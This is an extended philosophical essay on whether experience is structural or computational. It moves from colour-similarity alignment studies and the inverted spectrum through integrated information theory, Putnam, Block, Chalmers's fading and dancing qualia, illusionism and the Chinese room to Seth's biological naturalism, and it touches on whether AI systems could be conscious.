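Suppose a man rates the same three colour patches as the woman did, but his answers are labelled with letters instead of colour names. A and B differ by 4.1, A and C by 2.9, and B and C by 5.2. Only one pairing comes close to her ratings of 4, 3 and 5, so A must be red, B purple and C orange. For larger sets, a computer looks for the pairing *f* that minimises the sum of (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*f*(*i*), *f*(*j*)))² over all pairs, where *D* and *D*′ are the two tables of distances. The method in the study, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport,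 also allows a colour to have several possible matches, each with its own probability.

The experimenters used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. They collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red-green deficiencies. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, which is too few to map one person's colours, so the experimenters pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared 20 random pairs of groups of each kind. The table shows how often, on average, the right colour was the most probable partner, or among the three or five most probable.

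| Groups compared | Most probable | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The near-chance score in the third row does not mean that typical and colour-blind groups have almost nothing in common in how they see colours. In one example, the colour distances for a typical and a colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. Reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map, and Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference probably spoiled the whole alignment.

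According to Allen, *New Scientist* called the study the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. But Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary, not sufficient, for having the same experiences, and they warn that ratings may reflect people's concepts as well as their experiences.

They also mention that the colour judgments of large language models can align with those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's judgments failed to align with those of colour-blind people, with a matching rate of about 1%. These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the right pattern of judgments is enough for colour experience. They are less of a problem for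 a structuralist who says only that position determines the quality of whatever a creature experiences, since a language model's judgments need not describe any experience of its own.

Pooled data also hide differences between individuals, which the team plans to study next, according to a University of Tokyo press release. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, used 58 colours and built a separate three-dimensional map for each participant. A person's own map was significantly better than a rival at predicting judgments that had been left out when the map was built, so at least some of the variation between people is not noise. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes a further test that would separately examine structure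 that everyone should share and learned structure that may differ between people.

### The inverted spectrum

John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men would use the same colour words, and nobody would find out. If this is possible, two people could agree about every similarity between colours and still have different experiences, and structuralism would be false.

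The exchange would go unnoticed only if it left every judgment of similarity unchanged. It would have to be a symmetry of colour space, meaning a rearrangement *f* of the colours such that *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, where *d* is the distance between them. The woman's three colours have no symmetry except the one that leaves every colour where it is. Someone to whom orange things looked purple and purple things looked orange would rate red and orange a 4, where she rated them a 3. If red had been 4 units from both orange and purple, exchanging those two would have changed none of the ratings.

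Whether two colours could be swapped without anyone noticing depends on the shape of human colour space. In *Color, consciousness, and the isomorphism constraint*, Palmer (1999) tested Locke's story of swapped colours against what psychologists know about which colours look alike, which look like mixtures and how we sort them into categories. Human colour space appears to be lopsided. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person who saw the two swapped would say that a lemon looks darker than a sapphire. A swap of red and green is harder to detect by lightness, but it could still show because light red looks like a colour of its own, pink, and light green does not.

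The alignment experiments support Palmer indirectly. If the 93-colour map had been symmetrical, the computer would have had two equally good ways of matching one group to another, and would have picked the wrong one about half the time. It actually picked the right one much more often than that. This is not conclusive, because an uneven choice of colours could make the map asymmetrical even if colour vision were symmetrical.

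*Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999), a commentary on Palmer, objects that his constraints leave many other transformations open. For example, no asymmetry could rule out replacing all our colour qualities with alien ones related in the same ways. The commentary also objects that the asymmetries are accidents of human vision. Functionalists make a claim about every possible mind, and some possible creature might have a perfectly symmetrical colour space.

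Suppose that red and green are mirror images in a creature's colour space. The creature can tell them apart, so they are two qualities. But every relation red has to the rest of the space is matched by one that green has, so a purely structural description fits both equally well. A structuralist can say that the two qualities are distinct but differ in no other way. This is consistent, but it is much easier to believe about two corners of a square than about two colours.

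Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the experimenters, appeals to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in the branch of mathematics called category theory. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism (sameness of structure). The difficulty remains, because the lemma characterises each object by its relations to others whose identity we already take for granted, and a symmetrical exchange would change them all at once.

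### Why are the positions felt?

Even if human colour space has no symmetries, an objector can ask why there is any experience at its positions. A printed table of the distances between the 93 colours would have the same structure as the colour judgments, including the asymmetries, but nobody thinks that a filing cabinet containing the table experiences red.

Structuralists can reply that the relations must hold between states that a perceiver uses to tell things apart. This excludes the cabinet, but only by appealing to something besides position. And on Rosenthal's account, even states with the right role in perception can be unconscious. The most defensible version of structuralism is therefore that if a creature has experiences, their positions may settle which experiences they are, but not whether it has any. The structure-and-dynamics argument could then still rely on the fact that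 red looks some way, but not on the particular way it looks.

### Structure inside a single experience

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory to explain both why some systems have experiences and why those experiences feel as they do. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) hold that all quality is structure, by which they mean the parts and relations inside an experience, not the relations between red and other colours. In their view, this internal structure gives an experience its quality, and the experience's resemblance to others follows from it.

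Integrated information theory begins with five properties that its proponents think every experience has. Each experience exists for itself and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theory translates each property into a requirement on how the parts of a physical system can affect one another. In the theory, the conscious system is the set of units whose causal power over itself is maximally irreducible, which means roughly that treating the set as separate parts would lose the most causal power. Each subset of these units specifies a cause and an effect, which make up a "distinction" if they are irreducible. Overlaps between causes and effects are "relations". Distinctions and relations together form the cause-effect structure.

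The number Φ (phi) is meant to measure the quantity of an experience, while the form of the structure is the experience's quality. Φ alone could not specify both because, as Hendren and colleagues point out, an experience of pure space could have the same Φ as one with many kinds of content.

The account of visual space is among the most developed. Any region of the visual field includes smaller regions, overlaps its neighbours and joins with them into larger regions. Grasso and colleagues find matching relations in grids of units that resemble parts of the visual cortex. In a row of units connected in both directions, a group of three neighbouring units, C, D and E, specifies its cause and its effect over those same three units. If the connections run only one way, the group specifies its cause over D and E and its effect over C and D. This gives the structure a direction. They identify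 that direction with the way each moment seems to slip from now into the past.

Hendren and colleagues' account of colour is still a proof of concept. We cannot divide redness into parts by introspection, so they have to start from the brain. They conjecture that small, tightly connected groups of neurons specify a "kernel" for each colour, but deriving such structures from real tissue would take far too much computation. They suggest using the similarity data as a check, since a correct account of the kernels should predict that red looks closer to orange than to blue.

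The proposal gives structuralists an answer to Newman by specifying causation as the relation that matters. It is less clear whether it explains why anything is felt. Hendren and colleagues argue that other theorists start from physics and end with an unexplained identity, whereas starting from experience makes the identity intelligible. But someone can agree that every experience is unitary and still doubt that irreducible causal power is enough for experience. Starting from experience explains how Tononi arrived at irreducible causal power as a candidate, but does not settle whether it is the right one.

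The theory is structural but not computational. Two systems that run the table for Block's odd-or-even machine can differ greatly in how their parts affect one another, and so can have different cause-effect structures. For Tononi, any experience they had would depend on those structures and not on the table. Someone who accepts his view can therefore reject even the stronger form of step 1, the claim that experience differs in kind from all structure, without becoming a computational functionalist.

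Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the cause-effect structure will change an experience even when brain activity and behaviour stay comparable, and they say that failing to find this would count against the theory. For example, damage to part of the visual cortex should leave a blind region and also warp the space around it. Supporters of rival theories are now collaborating to test this. A positive result would link the experience of space to the brain's connections, but a computational functionalist could accept it, since changing the connections may also change what the brain computes. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to change the causal structure while keeping the computation the same. The person's reports would then probably stay the same too, so the experimenter would have no obvious way to tell whether the experience had changed.

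## The case that a mind is a computation, feeling included

Computational functionalists hold that changing a brain's causal structure would make no difference to experience as long as the computation stayed the same. Lerchner (2026) rejects this view in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, but says it dominates current debates about whether AI systems could be conscious. To reach the view, its supporters first had to come to think of the brain as a computing device, and then to identify pain and other mental states with states of the computation.

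Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, took the first step in 1943, though it did not concern feeling. They treated a neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire together. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one. An input that stops the neuron from firing supplies "not". Networks of these switches can compute any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". McCulloch and Pitts also claimed that a network with an unlimited tape for memory could compute whatever a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised general-purpose computer, can compute.

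### Putnam and the octopus

*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), first published in 1967 under another title, proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis, not as a definition of the word "pain". He thought pain might turn out to be a functional state, much as heat turned out to be the motion of molecules.

His machines have tables like that of Block's odd-or-even machine, except that the entries are probabilities. A machine in S1 that receives a certain input might move to S2 nine times out of ten. The inputs come from sense organs, and the outputs drive muscles. Putnam's hypothesis has four clauses:

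1. Every organism that can feel pain is a machine of this sort.
2. Every such organism has a table of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a table of that kind.
4. The organism is in pain exactly when its sensory inputs include some from a certain set.

Putnam admitted that clause 1 is empty, because everything is such a machine under some description. He later developed this remark into an argument against functionalism. He expected the tables in clause 2 to include preferences and some ability to learn from experience. The inputs in clause 4 would normally signal damage to the body, and the organism would have a strong preference against them.

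The rival hypothesis was that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Its supporters have to find a state that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes independently. But the theory also requires a shared state of this kind for every other mental state. If hunger, for example, has one chemistry in octopuses and another in mammals, the theory fails. Putnam thought such a difference overwhelmingly likely. Animals that behave alike probably have similar functional organisation, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence that they have similar chemistry.

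Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realisability, because different physical states can realise one mental state. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), adds that the argument needs more than a difference in materials. Wood and metal can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average energy. The brain-state theorist needs a similar physical property, shared by all the systems that could run a given table and by nothing else, and Block could not think of a remotely plausible candidate.

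Putnam's argument weakens the brain-state theory more than it supports functionalism. Euan McLean, in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, points out that octopus pain and human pain could play the same role and feel different. If we assume that they feel the same because they play the same role, we have already assumed functionalism. Octopuses, like humans, have neurons, so the animals in Putnam's argument differ from one another much less than a brain differs from a computer.

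### A nation in place of a brain

Block accused functionalists of "liberalism", by which he meant attributing minds to things that lack them. His simplest example is a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist has to define pain without using mental words, so on this theory being in pain means being in a state that skin damage causes, and that causes both "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. Anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch" that meets this definition and feels nothing.

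Functionalists reply that the real role of pain is far more complicated. So Block described a system as complex as a person. It has a body like yours, but its hollow head is full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons work the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one entry in the table that describes you. For example, one man waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. In a larger version, the people of China do this work by radio for an hour.

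From the outside, the system behaves just as you would. In a passage reproduced in *The China Brain*, Block says we have at least an initial reason to doubt that there is anything it is like to be such a system. He called this the Absent Qualia Argument. If the system has no experiences, the right computation is not enough for experience.

Putnam's clause 3 would exclude both the hollow head and the nation, because the people in them can feel pain themselves. He included it so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. But it is hard to see why it should matter whether the parts can feel pain. If biologists discovered that tiny creatures with feelings of their own operated your neurons, you would not conclude that you had never felt pain.

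*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) explains a reply from Paul and Patricia Churchland. They calculated that the system would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, so our intuitions about a billion are irrelevant. The figure is so large because each person handles one entry, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of signals. A hundred million signals that can each be on or off have about 10^30,000,000 combinations. The reply fails if each person does the job of one neuron instead, because a hundred billion people would then be enough, about twelve times the number alive today.

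Chalmers (1995) gives a better reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. It seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce a feeling, and yet they do, so our sense of what is strange is a poor guide. This does not show that the nation would feel anything. The two sides still have opposing intuitions and no way to choose between them, so Chalmers designed two thought experiments to provide one.

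### Fading qualia

Both thought experiments concern what Chalmers calls functional organisation. A system's functional organisation consists of the number of its components, the number of states each can be in, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the current states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those states. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description would probably be enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at that level of detail and are in corresponding states. Their states must correspond because a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of one who is awake.

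Chalmers defends the principle that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have exactly the same kind of experience. To argue for it, he first supposes that it is false and that he has an isomorph called Robot, made of silicon chips, that experiences nothing.

1. A surgeon replaces one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did.
2. The surgeon goes on replacing neurons until none are left. The result is a copy of Robot.
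3. The functional organisation is the same at every stage, so the patient's behaviour never changes.
4. The patient has experiences at the start and none at the end. They must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If they vanish suddenly, a whole field of experience depends on a single neuron, or even on a few molecules inside it. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If they fade, some patient along the way has faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe praises the bright red uniforms at a basketball game but sees a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge.
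7. Joe is conscious and perfectly rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
8. This is very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

John Searle had described a patient who knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could correspond to his new beliefs and feeling of horror, since every part is doing what it did before. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

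The argument also applies to Block's nation, because the surgeon could replace the neurons with people carrying radios. These people could then take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work using written records, which is close to Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that the whole system would still have experiences, although that person would not share them.

### Dancing qualia

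Even if Joe is impossible, Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, as in the inverted spectrum. The patients between them could see various purples without being wrong about how vivid their experiences were or how many shades they saw. The asymmetry of human colour space counts against only some versions of the inverted spectrum, and Chalmers's second argument would rule out the others.

Suppose a woman sees an apple as red and her silicon isomorph sees it as blue. Imagine a series of systems between them, with 10% of the brain replaced with silicon, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The systems on either side of that step differ in only a tenth of their parts. A surgeon takes one of these two systems and adds a copy of the other's version of the circuit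 where they differ. A switch determines which version is connected to the rest of the brain.

When someone flips the switch, the colour the patient sees in the apple changes, and flipping it back and forth makes the colours dance. Yet she cannot notice, even if she is staring at the apple, because both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way. She doesn't flinch, hesitate or think that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the story of Joe. The same argument works against the possibility of a silicon system with no experience, since the switch would then make vivid colours go faint and come back.

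He adds that the molecules in our brains change all the time while our neurons keep doing the same jobs. If the material could affect experience without affecting function, the colours we experience might be switching back and forth now without our noticing. Someone who thinks biology matters can answer that one set of biological molecules is as good as another, but they then have to say what those molecules share that a chip lacks.

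Chalmers notes that the argument does not rule out a swap between two almost indistinguishable shades, or a change at the edge of the visual field where the patient is not paying attention. He also limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, because replacing half of it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

Both arguments assume that a rational and attentive person would notice a large change in her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this assumption. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real difference if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals from the back as before. McLean reports another of Schwitzgebel's objections, that the people who need convincing already distrust what Robot says about its experiences and have no obvious reason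 to trust a patient who is half silicon.

These objections seem strong. People ordinarily notice when their experiences change, but their brains also start working differently, as Chalmers himself points out about falling asleep. So we cannot infer from everyday evidence what would happen if experience changed and function did not. An experiment would not settle it either, since the patient would report no change whether or not experience had changed. Chalmers has shown that anyone who denies his principle must accept that introspection can fail completely in a healthy mind. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it is not absurd.

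Chalmers's conclusion depends on the laws of nature in our world. He allows that Robot might feel nothing in a possible world with different laws, and he calls his view nonreductive functionalism. He can therefore accept step 1 of the six-step argument, that experience differs in kind from quantity and structure, and still hold that the right computation is accompanied by experience. Putnam had also noticed that functionalism is compatible with dualism, since a body and a soul together could run a machine table.

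The principle does not by itself imply that a computer could be conscious. According to Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it is compatible with only neurons and similar cells being able to have the right functional organisation. To conclude that a computer could be conscious, Chalmers also needs the premise that a computer can do what neurons do, which he accepts. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, attributes to him the view that the right kind of Turing-equivalent computation would have a mind.

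### Denying that anything is left over

Chalmers needs a law of nature to connect experience with computation, but illusionists think that once we have explained what the brain does, there is nothing left to connect. Dennett compared consciousness to the display on a computer screen. The folders on the screen are a useful simplification of what is happening inside the machine, where there are no actual folders.

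Keith Frankish, the philosopher who named illusionism, accepts that pain is a real state that seizes a person's attention, makes her pull away and spoils her mood. But when she introspects, her brain represents this state as having a simple, private quality that no description can convey, and Frankish thinks that nothing has that quality. On his view, scientists have to explain why we are so convinced that our experiences have such qualities. A computational theory might well explain this, because it is a question about how the brain produces judgments.

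The usual objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. When a stick in water looks bent, we can separate the look from the stick, but a pain seems to be just how it feels. Frankish replies that the illusion consists of how the brain represents its own states and what we are then disposed to think and say, none of which requires a felt quality. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the belief that pain has a felt quality, and most people are more sure of that than of any theory.

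Frankish thinks that even the weakest definition of qualia, as whatever makes seeing turquoise different from seeing brown, is unstable. Either it refers only to differences in how we react and judge, which a functional explanation covers, or it reintroduces private qualities. If he is right, step 1 of the six-step argument isn't about anything, and Joe is no puzzle, because he has the same reactions and judgments as Chalmers and there is nothing else for him to lack.

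Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, expressed a related idea in the title of a 2008 essay, *How an Algorithm Feels From Inside*. He imagines a network that sorts blue egg-shaped objects from red cubes. Units for colour, shape and other features all connect to a central unit that stands for the category. Someone whose brain worked like this could know every feature of an odd purple object and still feel that a question remained about whether it was *really* one of the blue eggs. Yudkowsky advises explaining the feeling by looking at the network instead of trying to answer the question. On this approach, our feeling that experience is something extra might have a similar explanation.

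Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, holds that experience is how certain algorithms look from the inside, not something extra they produce. He does not think there is a precise fact about which algorithms qualify, so he thinks the boundary depends partly on what we decide to care about.

If "from within" means only that the algorithm represents its own states, the view is illusionism. If it means that there is something it is like to be the algorithm, the view is Loar and Papineau's identity theory, with an algorithm in place of a brain state. Chalmers's objection to that theory would then apply here too, because nobody could deduce the feeling from a description of the algorithm.

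### How closely must a program match the brain?

Chalmers assumed that a neuron-by-neuron description would probably be detailed enough. McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, doubts that any description much simpler than the full physics would be enough. In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, McLean distinguishes two claims. The theoretical claim is that a simulation of every atom in a brain would have that brain's experiences. No ordinary computer on Earth could run such a simulation in real time. The practical claim is that a much coarser simulation would also have those experiences, which is the one that matters to anyone who hopes to upload a mind.

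The practical claim is true only if some description of the brain meets three conditions. It has to be simple enough for a computer to run. It has to determine every detail of what the person experiences. And it has to be causally closed, meaning we could predict the brain's later states from its earlier ones and its inputs, without using details the description leaves out.

The obvious candidate for a simple description of the brain is a record of which neurons fire and when. McLean argues that this record is not causally closed, meaning that things it leaves out affect when neurons fire. McLean's example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP carries signals between astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons but affect how neurons behave. It also breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less and makes us sleepy. Inside a neuron, it helps produce another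 molecule that can alter the cell's next response in less than a second. A simulation that includes ATP also needs to include whatever affects how ATP moves, such as small changes in temperature, and the description soon stops being simple.

McLean also thinks that evolutionary pressure did not favor separating the mind's software from its hardware. Engineers keep them apart so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind, and the separation wastes energy. Natural selection builds each new feature out of what is already there, much as a hurried programmer reuses old code, until all the parts depend on each other.

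This is a problem for the story of the surgeon too. If all these details matter, each chip has to detect many kinds of molecule at every point on its surface and make new ones, and it has to be as small and fast as a neuron. McLean suspects that only a neuron could do all this. Chalmers answers such worries by arguing that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if his principle held only for those. That may save the principle, but it does not help anyone build a conscious machine from chips.

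Functionalists answered McLean in the comments on the essay. Steven Byrnes imagines that the manager of his building sets the thermostat to either 20°C or 20.1°C. The tiny difference in brain temperature would eventually lead him to think different thoughts, but he would have the same mind either way. He doubts functionalists ever meant to promise an exact replay of a person's thoughts.

A comment on McLean's later essay makes a similar point about programs that use random numbers to estimate an answer. If the true answer is 8.00, one run might give 7.98 and another 8.01. Reproducing either run exactly would require the same random numbers, but both runs use the same algorithm. If we replaced all the random numbers with their average, the program might return 942. So the program needs randomness, but almost any source of randomness will do. McLean agrees, and says the real worry is about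 details that affect the brain systematically. It is then an empirical question whether the brain's small-scale chemistry is mostly noise or carries patterns that thought and feeling depend on.

Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, thinks most of the brain's chemistry just keeps signals moving between neurons. If consciousness depended on all of it, he argues, we would pass out whenever our electrolytes were slightly off balance. This is good evidence that consciousness in general survives small disturbances, though the exact character of an experience might be more sensitive to them. JBlack, another commenter, objects that a simulation without *the same* experiences as a brain might still have some. McLean accepts this and says the essay was about the stronger claim.

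The most natural position for a functionalist is therefore that a rough match to the human mind is enough. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* describes a system that divides what it sees into objects, stores long-term memories, monitors its own body and goals, and performs the other important functions of a human mind. It suggests that such a system is "probably close enough" even if the details differ. This is plausible, but Chalmers's arguments do not support it, because they apply only to systems that match a brain closely enough to share all its dispositions to behave, and nobody has built such a system.

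### Computational functionalism as a working hypothesis

Researchers can use computational functionalism without first proving it. In a 2023 report on whether AI systems could be conscious, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted it as a working hypothesis. They took several scientific theories of consciousness and turned each into a list of properties to look for in a machine, for a total of fourteen indicators.

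Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. Its supporters think the brain contains many specialised systems, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The researchers ask whether a machine has specialised systems that run in parallel, whether it has a workspace too small to hold everything at once, whether the contents of the workspace reach all the systems, and whether the machine can use the workspace to consult them one after another. A machine with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues published a revised version of the method in 2025.

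Their results depend on the hypothesis, because if computation is not enough for experience, a machine could have all fourteen properties and feel nothing. The method also has a gap for those who accept the hypothesis. *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* points out that a functionalist needs one theory of which organisation is required and another of what it takes for a physical system to implement it, and the indicators mostly concern the first.

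Chandaria and colleagues start from a weaker assumption. They grant that experience supervenes on how a system is organised, and then ask how detailed a description of that organisation has to be, which is McLean's question in a more general form. They distinguish five levels:

- how the system behaves
- what it computes
- how its parts affect one another, which is what matters in integrated information theory
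- how it maintains itself as a living body
- how it interacts with its environment

Theorists who think that consciousness requires a particular material are treated separately, since such a requirement could apply at several levels.

A user of the framework estimates how likely each level is to be the one that matters, and how likely a given machine is to have what that level requires. The overall probability is the average of the second set of estimates, weighted by the first. In a simplified example with invented numbers, someone gives the computational level a weight of 70% and the living body 30%, and thinks a machine has a 60% chance of meeting the computational requirement and a 1% chance of meeting the bodily one. Her answer is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 42%. If she swapped the two weights but kept the same estimates for the machine, her answer would fall to about 19%.

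Chandaria and colleagues' figures for current language models ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%. They warn that the figures rest on assumptions chosen to illustrate the method and should not be read as estimates of how likely the models are to be conscious. The choice of weights affected the result as much as the interpretation of the evidence did.

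## The case that simulating a mind does not produce experience

In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected AI to become conscious within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100, according to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*. Critics of computational functionalism think a computer could simulate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing. John Searle argued that following a program is not enough for understanding. Others believe experience depends on living processes or brain chemistry. Proponents of integrated information theory think the parts of a computer affect one another in the wrong way to produce experience. John Lucas and Roger Penrose tried to use a theorem of logic to prove that no program can match a human mathematician. Any of these arguments could succeed even if the others failed.

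### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Some enthusiasts claimed that a program giving the same answer understood the story.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself doing a program's work in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the stories nor his answers. A computer running the program would only do what he does, so Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

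He later put the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal rules are not enough to give symbols content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The Chinese room story supports the third premise, the one most critics attack.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, including the rulebook and the slips of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

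A weakness of this answer is that Searle relies on the man saying, in English, that he doesn't understand Chinese. When asked in Chinese, the man says he does. Searle's critics say that memorising the program might create a second mind in the same head, and that the first mind's ignorance is no evidence about the second. Searle found this absurd, but Chalmers accepts a similar conclusion about a single person who does the work of a whole brain.

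Supporters of the robot reply want to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that they have already conceded that a program alone is not enough. He also imagined himself working inside the robot. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the legs, but he would still see only characters. Supporters can accept his first point and still think that the robot understands, because they hold that symbols get their content from causal links to things, and the man inside need not know about those links.

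A third reply was to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the network copies the pattern of neural firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who rejects the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves because he waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are too weak and oscillate too slowly for anyone to see. Likewise, a man shuffling paper may be too slow and simple a system for us to recognise any understanding in it. Searle thought the comparison failed because electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own,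 while a formal program has none. His answer depends on whether running a program is a physical fact about a machine, and he later denied that it is.

The Chinese room also concerns understanding, not feeling. The man inside has experiences but doesn't know what the characters mean. Someone could accept everything Searle wrote about the room and still think the right program would feel pain.

### Simulated storms

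In the same paper, Searle argued more generally that there is no reason to expect a simulated mind to be a real one, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched.

But simulating some things does reproduce them. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 really adds them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts this for intelligence, because intelligence is a matter of what a system does. A computer that simulates a chess player, for example, does play chess. But he points out that rain involves water and digestion involves food, so a simulation of either lacks something essential. He says we can be sure that simulating something will produce it only if computation is enough for it.

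Some computationalists reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. As Seth says, this assumes that a simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute. The storm analogy also assumes a disputed point, that experience is more like rain than like addition. It will seem natural to someone who already thinks that experience differs in kind from all structure, but not to a functionalist.

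Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma give a recent version of the computationalist reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. A climate model simulates a storm because scientists interpret its numbers as pressures and temperatures. But the computer also has its own organisation, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets those numbers. Kanai and Ma think we should ask whether this organisation includes whatever experience depends on. If it does, calling the machine a simulation doesn't change whether it has experience.

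They illustrate what they mean by organisation with a device that has two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, the device receives an input *u* and updates both registers:

new *x* = old *y*

new *y* = 1 if exactly one of old *x* and *u* is 1, and 0 otherwise

The output is *x*. Suppose both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1. The registers (*x*, *y*) become (0, 1), then (1, 0), then (0, 0), and the outputs are 0, 1, 0.

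A recording could play back 0, 1, 0, but it would be wrong for most other inputs. A table could avoid this by listing the right output for every possible series of inputs. But changing *y* from 0 to 1 inside the original device would change its next output from 0 to 1, and an ordinary table contains nothing that corresponds to *y*. Kanai and Ma conclude that the table copies the device's behaviour but not its organisation. A brain simulation would have to match the brain's organisation as well, so that interfering with its inner parts had the same effects as interfering with the brain's.

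Their main result is that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, then any machine with the same organisation as a brain has the same experiences. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions and do not claim that any digital computer meets the condition. They say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify what it lacks. That seems fair, but computationalists must likewise show that nothing else is needed.

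### Living processes

Seth thinks a simulation lacks life. He defends biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle and uses for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense but would not need to contain carbon.

Seth first argues that we may not be able to separate what a brain does from its material. This is close to McLean's argument about ATP, and Seth adds further examples. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by passing through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging forms of oxygen from building up inside them, in which case their firing both sends a signal and maintains the cell.

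Even an electronic circuit can depend on its material in this way. Adrian Thompson used a computer version of natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the winning designs relied on how close certain components were to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Natural selection could easily have made the brain depend on its material too.

Seth also draws on an argument about energy. A program can outlast any particular computer because computers constantly correct small errors, so that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. This correction uses a lot of energy, and brains use very little. So if brains compute, they probably do so in a way that is inseparable from their tissue. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this "mortal computation".

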